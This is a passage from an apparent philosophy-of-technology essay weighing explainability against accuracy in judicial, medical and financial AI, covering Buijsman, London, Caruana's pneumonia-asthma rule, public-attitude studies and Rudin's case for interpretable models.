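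### Explaining the decision without explaining the model

Buijsman distinguishes procedural from outcome-based reasons for demanding explanations. Procedural reasons, such as Vredenburgh's and Lazar's, hold even if explanations never improve a decision. Outcome-based reasons rest on the claim that explanations lead to better decisions. He develops the outcome-based reasons to answer opponents who care only about accuracy, and his main point is that a system's accuracy can differ from that of the people who use it.

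In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were fake and then saw the verdict of an AI system that was right 86% of the time. They scored 53.9% with its help, while a control group scored 55.5% without it. When they disagreed with the system, they kept their own answer 72% of the time. Other people rely on AI too much. Dell'Acqua had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 job candidates, and those with an 85% accurate system did worse than those with a 75% accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. Candelon and colleagues found a similar problem with a language model. Management consultants who used GPT-4 on a business problem for which it lacked context gave answers 23% worse than those of consultants working alone.

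None of these participants was a judge or a doctor, and GPT-4 is far behind current models. The studies show that an accurate system does not always lead to accurate decisions, but they do not show that explanations would fix this. Buijsman admits that the usual explanation methods have made little difference in experiments, but he thinks better ones would help. He also thinks institutions that know why an error happened are more likely to prevent the next one. He concedes that if an opaque system still produces better results despite these difficulties, there is no outcome-based argument against it. The case for transparency would then rest on procedural reasons alone.

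He concludes that people must be able to explain the decision, which doesn't always require explaining the system. Opaque AI may support a high-stakes decision if a person can reach and justify it on other grounds. For example, Zhang and colleagues built a system for suspected sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It suggests possible diagnoses and further tests but doesn't determine whether the patient has sepsis. The doctor orders the tests, reads the results and can explain the diagnosis from those results alone.

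Buijsman's breast-screening example is less clear-cut. In a trial by Dembrower and colleagues, one radiologist and one AI system examined each scan independently, and a flag from either led to further tests. A woman whom only the AI flagged has to go back to hospital, and nobody can tell her what in the scan triggered the flag. Buijsman accepts this because her final diagnosis won't depend on the AI, but the recall is itself a decision that burdens her.

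If a court has a language model issue the ruling in an eviction dispute, no person can explain that ruling, so Buijsman's test forbids this use. The health insurer in his other example could automate approvals because no claimant contests being paid. A civil court can't do the same, because whatever one party wins, the other loses. A welfare agency could automate the claims it grants in full.

If a judge signs a ruling that the model proposed, the decision repeats the model's output, which Buijsman warns against. The judge can write separate reasons, but after reading a fluent draft may not know whether those reasons came from the file or from the draft. The court could protect the judge's independence by requiring the judge to form a view before seeing the proposal, but participants in the hotel experiment also answered first, and then mostly ignored the system when it disagreed with them.

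A model that only summarises the case file looks more like the sepsis tool, because the judge still weighs the evidence. But a summary can omit evidence, whereas the sepsis tool leads the doctor to more of it. If the summary leaves out the message in which the tenant reported a leak, the judge may give honest and orderly reasons that overlook the leak. The court can fix this without knowing why the model left the message out. It can require a page reference for every statement, show the summary to both parties before the hearing, and have the judge read any document they say is missing. The tenant knows about the message and is likely to notice its absence.

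### What a litigant must be able to contest

Courts are already trying out such uses. *Procedural Justice and Judicial AI* (Metikoš and van Domselaar, 2025) describes a Rotterdam pilot in which generative AI helps judges write criminal verdicts. In Brazil, a system called INACIA uses a language model to classify cases as grounded in law, not grounded in law or inconclusive, and to write out its reasons. ADELE, a pilot for Italian and Bulgarian judges, can predict the outcome of a case but can explain only in general terms how it makes predictions.

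Metikoš and van Domselaar use four theories of fair procedure to work out what a litigant needs to challenge such a system. The economic theory, which they take from Richard Posner, is that procedure should minimise the combined cost of judicial errors and running the courts. Ronald Dworkin held that litigants have a right to the result the law entitles them to, but not to the most accurate procedure possible. Dignitarian theorists value procedures that treat people as rational agents who can take part in the argument. Relational theorists add that people's self-respect depends on how institutions treat them, so a court should listen even when listening can't change the result.

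All four theories support explaining the particular case rather than describing the system in general, though the economic theory supports this only when enough is at stake to justify the expense.

The theories differ on whether explanations must be faithful. If contestation exists to correct errors, an unfaithful explanation is nearly useless, since the tenant may spend her hearing rebutting a factor that barely affected the decision. If it exists so that people can participate, a plausible explanation may be enough, because she can still argue with the reasons the judge gives. Metikoš and van Domselaar warn that a profiling tool could then sort defendants by ethnicity while the court gives each of them a courteous, readable explanation that conceals it.

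The theories divide in the same way over accuracy. Under Posner's and Dworkin's theories, explanations are unacceptable if they make wrong verdicts substantially more likely, but such explanations can be acceptable under theories that value participation for its own sake. Metikoš and van Domselaar start from the relational theory but add that contestation must be effective. They want explanations that are specific, faithful and usable by people without much money, time or technical knowledge, so they argue that courts should use inherently interpretable models, even though these are sometimes less accurate. They note that this rule might exclude language models from legal proceedings altogether.

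Metikoš and van Domselaar also suggest that litigants who can contest a tool may make up for its lower accuracy by catching its errors. Suppose an opaque tool leads judges to the wrong result in 5 cases out of 100 and a readable one in 7. If litigants can catch none of the opaque tool's errors, they must catch at least three of the readable tool's seven for the court to end up with fewer wrong results. That seems possible where lawyers study the explanations, and much less likely in a benefits tribunal where people represent themselves. Metikoš and van Domselaar recognise this inequality and want courts to help litigants contest the tools, but they give no figures on how many errors litigants would catch.

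Without such figures, requiring a less accurate tool is hard to justify to someone who is wrongly evicted because of it. Courts can often avoid the choice by keeping the model out of the ruling itself, as with the checked summary, so that the litigant contests the judge's own reasons. But this is slower, and backlogs also keep people from getting justice. They are a large part of why courts want these tools.

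### The clinician's answer to the patient

A doctor needs the patient's informed consent, which requires the patient to understand what the doctor proposes, what it may achieve and what the alternatives are. Chan, whom Buijsman cites, holds that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy requires doctors to be able to explain a diagnosis or recommended treatment.

Cheon (2025), in *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics*, argues that doctors and patients both need explanations, but for different reasons. If a model reports that a mark on the skin is cancer without giving grounds, and the doctor doesn't know when the model is reliable, the doctor has no basis for accepting or rejecting the result. Cheon asks how the doctor can then be responsible to the patient for accepting it. The patient needs an explanation to know whether trust in the system is warranted. Cheon thinks trust requires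 more than reliability, because a trustworthy party also responds to the fact that somebody is counting on it. Since software can't do this, the people and institutions around it must respond to the patient's reliance.

Cheon treats the duty to explain as prima facie, meaning it binds unless a weightier duty overrides it. In an emergency there may be no time to explain, and where an opaque model diagnoses much better than the alternatives, the patient's health may come first. The duty also does not require explaining every mechanism. Doctors may prescribe a pill whose mechanism is unknown, provided they have proof that it is safe and effective and know when to use it.

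By the same reasoning, an unexplained result can justify some of a doctor's decisions but not others. Suppose a biopsy confirms skin cancer in 60 of every 100 patients for whom the model gives a positive result. The doctor can tell the patient this and recommend a biopsy, which leaves a small scar and should settle the question. The patient can then give informed consent, even though neither of them knows how the model works. The same figure would not justify major surgery without a biopsy, because 40 of every 100 patients would have the operation unnecessarily, and the doctor could give no reason to think this patient wasn't one of them.

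Treatment recommendations also contain judgements about what matters. A model that recommends another round of chemotherapy may in effect rank two extra months of life above two months at home. A patient who would choose differently needs to know that the recommendation depends on this ranking, and the model's success rate won't show this.

Those who put accuracy first, such as the ethicist Alex London, also favour medicine as an example. Lazar answers that medicine is a special case because trials can measure whether a treatment works, patients in a good health system have reason to trust their doctors, and doctors and patients both want the patient to recover. These conditions are often missing when a government predicts who will commit fraud or reoffend. An official may therefore be unable to rely on a record of accuracy where a doctor could.

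### Whether people meet the same standard

Human deciders often can't give their reasons, although everything so far assumes they can. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, review evidence that much human decision-making is opaque too. They worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. A judge may cite the statute when mood or upbringing was the deciding factor. Litigants still contest the published reasons, without asking for an account of what happened in the judge's brain. According to Metikoš and van Domselaar, Zerilli and colleagues would accept the same kind of explanation from AI, even if it only approximates what happened inside the model.

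Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues think people demand more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide, as Young (2022) reported for the British Psychological Society.

In *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, Hill reduces the double standard argument to two premises: opaque AI is at least as transparent as human deciders, and if so, the concern that it should be more transparent is mistaken. Hill rejects the second premise. It is doubtful, because if judges and models both fall short of what litigants deserve, both should improve. But this reply weakens the case for banning the model, since the litigant gains no transparency if the judge who would replace it is just as opaque.

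Lazar's answer concerns the first premise. An institution can show what procedure it followed, what evidence it used, what rationale it gave and whether it treated like cases alike, without relying on a judge's ability to introspect. A court could in principle show the same things about a model. Lazar therefore defends the demand for explanations without setting a higher standard for machines.

A judge's reasons are supposed to show that the law supports the ruling and that the judge was impartial. An appeal court can check the first from the text, regardless of who wrote it or why. The second requires that the stated reasons be the real ones. A judge who rules out of prejudice wrongs the defendant even if the written opinion is flawless, and a model that did the same would too. Courts guard against prejudice in judges with panels, appeals and rules on conflicts of interest. A model can be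 easier to check for prejudice, because courts can also run one file a thousand times and change only the defendant's ethnicity, which nobody can do with a judge.

In *Algorithmic and human decision making* (2022), Günther and Kasirzadeh defend a limited double standard, identifying two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than people. They also give two arguments against Zerilli and colleagues.

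Scale is a good reason for a higher standard. A tenant can't escape a bias that fifty courts and the appeal court share, and neither can an applicant whom every hospital screens with the same model. Pamuk adds that automation can remove the person one could have argued with, and that the factors a model relies on are less likely to make sense to the people it affects. These differences come from how institutions use models. A human official whose secret manual bound fifty courts would also owe the public more than a single judge does, because of the scale of the manual's effect.

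The symmetry thesis, a position from 2022, holds that people have the same right to an explanation whether a person or a machine decides. Its defenders point out that no decision is purely automated, since people choose the training data, set the thresholds and decide to use the system. They imagine an overworked doctor who phones to say that you have heart problems and need surgery, but explains nothing. You have as much of a complaint against the doctor as you would against a machine that did the same. On this view, the right arises when somebody is responsible for providing the missing reasons and you need them to make important plans. It doesn't cover trivial matters, such as why nobody warned you about a closed road.

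The symmetry thesis and Zerilli and colleagues both reject special treatment for machines. Zerilli and colleagues would lower the demands on AI to what people manage, while the symmetry thesis applies its demands to people too, and the doctor on the phone falls short of them. The thesis also allows that automated systems may violate the right more often, because we usually have some idea what a person's reasons will look like and seldom have any idea of a model's.

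### If a model could explain itself as well as a person

Under the symmetry thesis, a model that explained a recommendation as well as a good doctor would give the patient the explanation they are entitled to. The thesis's defenders accept this, though in 2022 they considered such a system science fiction. Language models can now write reasons as clearly as many doctors and judges, but those reasons may not be true. People often misreport their own reasons, so being as truthful as a person is a modest standard. It might be enough for advice to one patient who can get a second opinion, but it is too low for a model that decides thousands of cases, because a false account would hide the same fault in all of them.

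An official needs authority from the public as well as honest reasons. A model could always tell the truth about its reasons and justify an eviction faultlessly, yet have no authority to evict anyone. A legislature could grant that authority, but it would also have to name people who answer for the model's rulings and whom the public can remove.

Truthful explanations would make the biggest difference where a model advises. A judge could check each stated reason against the file and reject a proposed ruling that rested on a mistake, which would remove much of Buijsman's objection to proposals. But the judge would still have to do the checking, and the example of the recruiters with the more accurate system suggests that people may stop.

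## Whether proven accuracy is enough

A hospital that can't explain its model's output can still show how often the output is right. If that is all patients need, the second premise of the argument for transparency is false, and the difficulty of getting reasons out of a language model hardly matters. The case that accuracy is enough comes mainly from medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they couldn't explain.

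### Treatments nobody could explain

Alex London argued in 2019 that people who demand explanations from medical AI are judging medicine by the standards of structural engineering. A bridge engineer knows what loads the bridge must bear and how each material behaves, and can explain the calculation to a client. Such explanations deserve trust because engineers know most of the relevant causes.

Doctors often use treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before understanding its mechanism, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century although the reason it works remains uncertain. In both cases, they relied on evidence that patients got better.

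London adds that plausible theories about causes have often misled medicine. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible made cancer less likely to return, until a series of clinical trials showed they were wrong. A mistaken theory of how drugs act led doctors to treat end-stage breast cancer with very high doses of chemotherapy and bone marrow transplants. Beta-carotene supplements also had a plausible rationale, but in a trial, people at high risk of lung cancer who took high doses developed more cancer and died at a higher rate than the control group, and the researchers stopped the trial early.

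Like Zerilli and colleagues, London points out that human judgement is opaque. A doctor treating someone who is very old or has several diseases has to adjust the treatment from experience, and may not be able to say what prompted the adjustment. Software is at least easier to test than the associations in a doctor's head.

He concludes that where knowledge of causes is incomplete, hospitals should choose systems by their accuracy compared with the alternatives. But he requires more evidence than a single good score. In his view, regulators should restrict each system to specific tasks on which it has proved accurate. Developers should test it on several data sets and find out where it fails. Trials should compare it with standard care and measure results that matter to patients, and hospitals should keep auditing it afterwards.

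The comparison with drugs is imperfect. A doctor who prescribes lithium may not know how it acts on the brain, but does know why this patient should have it, because the symptoms fit a disorder that lithium is known to relieve. If an opaque model recommends lithium, the doctor may not know why this patient should have it either. London can reply that doctors sometimes can't explain their choices, but a patient can at least ask whether the doctor considered their kidney disease. The comparison with aspirin and lithium therefore supports using models whose internal workings nobody understands, but gives less support to decisions that nobody can give reasons for.

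### Two hundred missed cases

Choosing an interpretable model over a more accurate opaque one could lead to more deaths. In a hypothetical case, a hospital group tests 10,000 patients for a cancer that 2,000 of them have. An opaque model misses 300 of these cases and an interpretable model misses 500, and both raise the same number of false alarms. If doctors follow whichever model they have, choosing the interpretable one leaves 200 more people with an undetected cancer. If earlier treatment would have saved one in ten of these people, the choice results in 20 more deaths.

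The benefits of a readable model have to be weighed against those deaths, and most patients gain little from it. Patients it flags will have a biopsy, and they will learn more from that than from any account of the model. The 500 patients it misses have the most to gain, because a doctor who can follow the model might notice that it ignored a family history of the disease. If doctors catch 200 of the 500 in this way and none of the opaque model's 300, each model leaves 300 cases undetected. If doctors would catch 30 of the 300 anyway by examining the patient, they must catch 230 of the 500 to match that, and 46% is a lot to expect of someone who has just read a reassuring result.

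A readable model also lets doctors treat patients as people who can take part in their own care. That matters, but it is hard to see how it could outweigh 20 deaths. Even Vredenburgh's test of tolerable cost favours the opaque model here, because someone whose cancer was missed for the sake of a readable model has a much stronger complaint than someone who got a correct result without reasons. London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that its benefits offset the risk.

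This reasoning assumes that the models perform as well in the clinic as they did in testing. Suppose the developers tested both models at hospitals with one brand of scanner, but half of the patients attend hospitals with another. The opaque model has learned a pattern peculiar to the first brand, so it misses 15% of cancers there and 40% elsewhere. The interpretable model misses 25% everywhere. If there are 1,000 cancers at each set of hospitals, the opaque model misses 150 at the first and 400 at the second. That is 550 in total, 50 more than the interpretable model, even though the opaque model was chosen for its accuracy. The opaque model misses more cancers overall whenever more than 40% of patients attend hospitals with the other scanner.

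*Beyond Explainability* (Hackstadt, 2026), a student essay for an ethics centre at Santa Clara University, describes a sepsis model from the health software company Epic. A 2021 investigation found that the model performed worse than Epic had claimed and raised too many false alarms. The model also relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, such as an order for a diagnostic test, so some of its warnings added nothing to what they already suspected.

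London would answer, rightly, that developers should have tested the models where hospitals meant to use them. An interpretable model can fail in a new hospital too, because a rule that looks sensible may not hold there. But somebody may notice a suspicious rule before it harms anyone, whereas a trial reveals the fault only after enough patients have had the wrong result. Hospitals also can't assume that a regulator has checked a model. Hackstadt reports that in January 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration exempted certain tools that support clinical decisions from regulation.

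### The asthma rule

In the mid-1990s, researchers compared several ways of predicting which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that doctors could treat low-risk patients at home and admit the others to hospital. Neural networks were the most accurate, but the researchers decided not to use them on patients, as Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, explains in his slides *Transparent ML* (2017).

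Their reason came from a different model, which was less accurate but expressed what it had learned as written rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, his account for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, Caruana recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They thought the pattern was probably real. Doctors considered asthma so dangerous for someone with pneumonia that they treated these patients aggressively, often in intensive care. People with asthma also tended to seek help sooner. As a result, patients with asthma died less often than others.

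A model can accurately predict a low risk of death for pneumonia patients with asthma because they receive intensive care. A hospital that used this prediction to decide whom to admit would have withheld the treatment that lowered their risk. Suppose that 5 of every 100 asthma patients die with intensive care and 20 die without it, while the average for all pneumonia patients is 10. The model correctly predicts a 5% risk, classes asthma patients as low-risk and recommends sending them home, where 20 of every 100 would die.

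Testing the model on more records from the same hospitals would not have exposed the problem. The asthma patients in those records had also received intensive care, so the rule improved the model's score. The researchers assumed that the neural network had learned the same pattern, since it had trained on the same data. They could have corrected for asthma, but they could not read the network to find other patterns like it, so they used logistic regression instead. The readable model of pneumonia risk that Caruana and colleagues published in 2015 had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but they could see the error and correct it. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models* (2022), Caruana lists chest pain and heart disease as other conditions that a readable model had linked to lower risk.

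London draws a different lesson from the case. He points out that the prediction was correct, because asthma patients who receive the usual care die less often. It would be a mistake to use it to judge who would be in danger without that care. Caruana agrees that whether a model is correct depends on its use, and describes the pneumonia model as good for health insurers but in need of repair before it guides treatment.

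The doctors found the mistake by reading one line, whereas London relies on testing the decision the hospital actually wants to make. Here, that would mean a trial that sends some asthma patients home.

A trial could miss the harm a model does to a small group of patients. Suppose 1,000 patients receive the care that the model recommends. Sixty have asthma, and nine of them die who would have survived under usual care. If the model's advice saves twelve other patients, the trial shows three fewer deaths overall and the hospital adopts the model. The researchers would see the harm only if they thought to count asthma patients separately.

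Reading a model also has limits. The doctors recognised the rule as dangerous because they already knew that asthma is dangerous. Surgeons who believed in radical mastectomy would have seen nothing wrong with a rule recommending it, and might have deleted a correct rule against it. London also warns that people may mistake the associations in a readable model for causes and use the model for purposes nobody has tested. Neither reading nor testing can replace the other, so there is still reason to want a readable model even when it has a good test record.

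### From accurate predictions to healthier patients

In *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022) attribute to Alex John London the charge that favouring interpretable systems over more accurate ones is a "lethal prejudice". They reply that preferring accurate but opaque systems may itself harm patients.

Hatherley and colleagues argue, in part, that doctors don't always need the most accurate system. In a study by Cai and colleagues, some pathologists wanted software only to point out suspicious areas of an image, which they would then judge for themselves. Doctors may also refuse to use a system they can't follow. Hatherley and colleagues think this gives designers a reason to build interpretable systems, even if the doctors' attitude is a prejudice.

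Like Buijsman, they distinguish a system's accuracy from the results people get with it. They cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a program's advice even after seeing it perform well. This aversion is most common among experts, among people who have seen the program make a mistake, and when the program seems opaque.

In the cancer example, suppose that doctors working without a model miss 700 of the 2,000 cases. They follow the opaque model for 40% of patients and the interpretable one for 90%, and otherwise rely on their own judgement. The expected numbers of missed cases are then:

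- opaque model: 0.4 × 300 + 0.6 × 700 = 540
- interpretable model: 0.9 × 500 + 0.1 × 700 = 520

The less accurate model now leads to fewer missed cancers. It would lose this advantage if doctors followed the opaque model for more than 45% of patients, which they might do once the opaque model had proved accurate.

Hatherley and colleagues say that a less accurate model may lead to better health, but they don't cite a trial in which one did. They add that Rudin and others doubt whether interpretable models have to be less accurate. London had also asked for trials that measure patients' outcomes, so Hatherley and colleagues' argument applies mainly to hospitals that judge a model only by its test score.

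The two sides are closer than the talk of lethal prejudice suggests. London rejects a blanket preference for simple models. Hatherley and colleagues accept that opaque systems could benefit medicine substantially, though they don't think the more accurate model should always be preferred. The two sides disagree about what to do before anyone has compared patient outcomes. London would require supporters of the less accurate model to show that it has offsetting benefits, while Hatherley and colleagues think it is often uncertain which model would help patients more. Dangerous rules are harder to find in an opaque model, so a hospital has reason to demand more evidence before using one, but a large advantage in repeated trials could be enough.

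### Advising and deciding

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on whether medical AI must be explainable and found no consensus and no trend over time. In their view, the arguments for requiring explainability succeed against opaque systems that make decisions alone, because patients should be able to understand and appeal the decision process, but fail against systems that advise a clinician who also considers other evidence. They think many supporters of explainability write as if every opaque system made decisions alone.

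The review points out that patients already accept a good deal of uncertainty. By some estimates, up to two-thirds receive no biomedical explanation for at least one symptom, and doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. The review also compares opaque AI to clinical guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion without direct evidence, yet doctors use them as one consideration among several. This comparison is less convincing, because a doctor can read a guideline's rule and see that it doesn't fit a particular patient, but can't do the same with an unexplained recommendation.

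The distinction between advising and deciding also assumes that clinicians can tell good advice from bad. Blackman and Veerapen cite research on radiologists by Yu and colleagues, which found that clinicians struggle to do this and that inaccurate predictions can mislead them. They use the finding to question whether explanations would help doctors correct errors, but it equally undermines their own confidence in the clinician as a safeguard. If a doctor can't tell when the model is wrong and has no other evidence, the model is in effect making the decision.

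In *Justifiability and AI* (2026), Babic and colleagues propose that a model needs to be justifiable, not explainable. They distinguish motivating reasons, the considerations that led to a decision, from normative reasons, which count in favour of it. They argue that an explanation requires motivating reasons, which current post hoc methods can't provide, while a justification requires only normative ones. On their view, people can trust a justifiable model even if nobody can explain it.

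A strong test record seems to be a normative reason to rely on a model. It may satisfy a patient who mainly wants to get well, but it wouldn't help the mortgage applicant with the paid-off car loan correct the mistake. So the second premise is well founded for decisions that people have a claim to contest. It is weaker where a person mainly wants the best available prediction and a further test can confirm the result.

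### A model with no fixed task

London's proposal suits a program with one job. For example, researchers can test software that checks retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease by comparing its answers with existing diagnoses. A general language model accepts almost any text and can produce almost any text in reply. A doctor might use it to summarise a patient's record, suggest diagnoses, check a dose and draft a letter to an insurer. A good result on one of these tasks doesn't establish that the model is reliable at the others.

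Accuracy also means something different for language models than for conventional ones. For *Trade-offs in Financial AI*, Evite, Svetlova and Bucur (2025) interviewed twenty people who work with AI in finance. The interviewees judged conventional models, such as those that score borrowers, by measures such as the number of false positives and false negatives. For language models that answer questions about documents, they used accuracy to mean that the answer came from the source. Every sentence in a summary of a loan file could pass that test even if the summary left out a repaid debt.

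Testing an open-ended system thoroughly would take an enormous amount of work. By a common statistical rule of thumb, if a system makes no errors in n independent test cases, one can be about 95% confident that its true error rate is below 3/n. To show that a dangerous error occurs in fewer than one case in 1,000, a hospital would need 3,000 test cases without any such error. If it used the model for ten tasks in each of five departments and tested every combination separately, it would need 150,000 cases, and experts would have to check the answers. It might have to repeat much of this work whenever the supplier changed the model.

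Hospitals don't test doctors on every task either. They rely on examinations and supervised practice, and they know from long experience what a doctor who has passed both can usually do. Nobody has comparable experience with a language model that passes the same examination. The model may also make mistakes that a supervisor used to junior doctors wouldn't expect.

An institution can come much closer to London's standard if it gives up open-ended use. It can fix the task, the version of the model, the instructions and the type of document, and then test the result as it would any other medical device or credit model. A lender could compare the model's recommendations on mortgage files with what borrowers later repaid. But past decisions would have shaped this data, as they did with the asthma patients. The lender would have no repayment record for the people it had refused, so it couldn't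 tell how many of them would have repaid.

London accepts proven accuracy in place of an explanation. His argument gives little support to opaque language models in open-ended use, because nobody has proved that they are accurate there.

### What people choose

People seem to want AI to be both accurate and explainable, but many choose accuracy when they can't have both. Nussberger, Luo and colleagues (2022) ran seven studies with 2,475 participants in the United States and Britain for *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence*. Participants generally considered explanations important, especially when the stakes were high. On a five-point scale, the median rating was 5 for reviewing parole and 2 for organising photographs. Even for models with 90% accuracy, participants rated explanations as more than moderately important.

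In two of the studies, participants set a slider between a completely accurate system that nobody could explain and a completely explainable system with no accuracy. On average they leaned towards accuracy, and slightly more so when the stakes were high, though this difference was tiny in the larger study of 1,344 people. Nussberger and colleagues acknowledge that their instructions defined accuracy as making fewer mistakes, which may have made it more appealing. The design also favoured accuracy because few people would want a useless answer, even with a clear explanation.

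The participants in van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, had much more time to think. In February 2019, two citizens' juries of 18 people each met for five days in Manchester and Coventry, where they questioned expert witnesses and discussed four uses of AI. For each use, they chose between a fully explained system less accurate than a human expert, a partly explained system as accurate as an expert, and an unexplained system more accurate than an expert. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

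| Use | Full explanation, lowest accuracy | Partial explanation, middle accuracy | No explanation, highest accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Diagnosing stroke | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching donated kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Screening job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Criminal justice | 15 | 13 | 8 |

Jurors who favoured accuracy in medicine said it would save lives and avoid wasting kidneys. One compared a transplant to winning the lottery, where the winner doesn't need to know the order in which the balls came up. Jurors who favoured explanations said these let people learn how to improve their prospects and help humans find bias. The two juries disagreed about job applicants. In Coventry, 14 of the 18 jurors chose the middle of the three systems, while the Manchester jurors split evenly among them.

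*Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (Hunsicker, König and Langer, 2025) asked 468 people online to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were 75% accuracy with full transparency, 85% with partial transparency and 95% with none. The average choice was almost exactly the middle option. The odds of choosing greater accuracy were about 1.9 times as high in medicine as in hiring or credit, and 1.7 times as high as in criminal justice. But where the system would be used, the wording and whether participants had to justify their choice together explained only about 4% of the variation, so people disagreed widely about every use.

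The finance professionals interviewed by Evite and colleagues ranked accuracy, legal compliance, ease of understanding, cost and speed. They generally treated accuracy and compliance as conditions that a system had to meet before they would consider it. Ease of understanding then influenced whether their coworkers would use it. One interviewee had worked on a credit model that used unconventional data and helped a bank expand its credit card business by 40%. The business team couldn't follow the standard charts of what drove the scores, so the interviewee had to translate them into familiar terms. The interviewees came mostly from European institutions, where regulation may make explanations seem more important than they do elsewhere.

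These preferences matter morally. Vredenburgh's account of rights requires an interest that is weighty and widespread, and the surveys suggest that many people care about explanations. The juries' votes also fit Lazar's view that medicine is a special case. But these preferences can't settle what institutions owe people. The 33 of 36 jurors who would accept an unexplained kidney match can't waive an explanation on behalf of the other three. And none of the participants had just lost a job or a place on a transplant list because of the system they were judging.

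Participants in the experiments were also told how accurate each system was. Someone choosing between 75% and 95% accuracy doesn't have to consider whether the 95% will hold in a different hospital, or whether it depends on a rule like the one about asthma. The answers show what people would give up for accuracy they could count on, but in practice people often can't be sure a system's accuracy is reliable.

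When a choice affects only the person making it, an institution could let people decide for themselves. Nussberger and colleagues imagine a healthcare provider that offers patients either a highly accurate opaque program or a somewhat less accurate one they can understand. A court couldn't offer the same choice in an eviction case, because its ruling binds both the landlord and the tenant.

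## Whether transparency costs accuracy in conventional prediction models

People in the juries and surveys had to choose between accuracy and explanations, which assumes that an institution can't have both. That assumption is often false for conventional prediction models, which estimate a risk from a table of facts about a person.

The assumption that transparency costs accuracy is older than language models. The statistician Leo Breiman wrote in 2001 that "simple and interpretable functions do not make the most accurate predictors". He gave decision trees, which sort cases by a series of questions, an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Rudin (2025) replies in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* that Breiman was grading CART, his own algorithm from 1984. CART's middling results are weak evidence about how well a good tree can predict, because it picks its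 questions by rules of thumb and doesn't search for the best tree, which the computers of the time could hardly have done.

The best-known chart of the trade-off appeared in DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2016), a call for proposals from the US military's research agency. It plots the performance of several techniques against how explainable they are, with deep learning at the accurate but opaque end and decision trees at the other. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) points out that the chart isn't based on data and that neither axis has a scale. The chart is therefore evidence only of what many researchers believed.

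Rudin calls it a myth that transparency *necessarily* reduces accuracy. She accepts that some high-stakes task might need an opaque model, though she had not yet found one in her work on healthcare, criminal justice, power grids and credit. She also thinks that readable models can lead to better predictions. In New York, she helped predict failures in the electrical grid from messy records, some from the 1890s. On a fixed version of the data, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1%, but the team improved its predictions significantly by interpreting the results to find and correct faults in the data.

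### Why Rudin rejects explanations of opaque models

Rudin argues that an explanation that matched an opaque model in every case would be a copy of the model, and the lender could use it instead. Any simpler explanation must therefore differ from the model in some cases. The simple rules for the opaque lending model had this defect, since they matched it on only 95 of every 100 applications.

An imitation can also reproduce a model's outputs for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of the scores from COMPAS, a secret tool for predicting reoffending. Its model used race, and ProPublica accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race, and that its scores may be related to race only because age and criminal history correlate with race in the data. If so, defendants would still have reason to object to the unequal results, but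 a court order to remove race from the model would not change the scores.

Rudin's argument is strongest against simple models that approximate an entire opaque model. An explanation of a single decision can be true without approximating the model. For example, a lender can rerun an application with $1,000 less debt and see whether the refusal becomes an approval. Rudin doubts that this is enough for serious decisions, partly because such explanations don't help people account for facts outside the database. COMPAS, for instance, ignores how serious the current charge is. Judges are supposed to consider that themselves, but she suspects that many don't know COMPAS leaves it out.

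Her alternative to COMPAS is a short rule that predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, its error rates were similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks have a 1% chance of mistyping each entry, independently of the others, about 73% of defendants will have at least one error in their COMPAS file.

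This comparison is of limited use for judging the trade-off, because COMPAS may not be a complex model. Rudin notes that human experts designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. The three rules show that courts gain little from the secrecy, but not that a readable model can match a complex one.

### Many models that are almost equally good

Her general argument starts from something Breiman himself noticed and called the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same killing. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Let F be a family of models, L(f) the loss of a model f, which measures how badly it predicts, and f* the best model in the family. The set of nearly equally accurate models is then

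R(ε) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

If loss is the error rate, ε is one percentage point, and the best model is wrong in 27% of cases, then the set contains every model that is wrong in at most 28% of cases.

A large set of models probably contains a simple one. Suppose every complex model has a simple one within a small distance δ, meaning that the two make nearly the same predictions. If the set is large enough to contain everything within δ of some complex model, it also contains that model's simple neighbour. If it contains several such regions that don't overlap, it contains several simple models. In *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models*, Rudin, Zhong and colleagues (2024) defend the assumption that such simple neighbours exist for decision trees, on the grounds that a single deeper tree can always reproduce a sum of many small ones, and a shallow tree can often approximate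 the deeper one.

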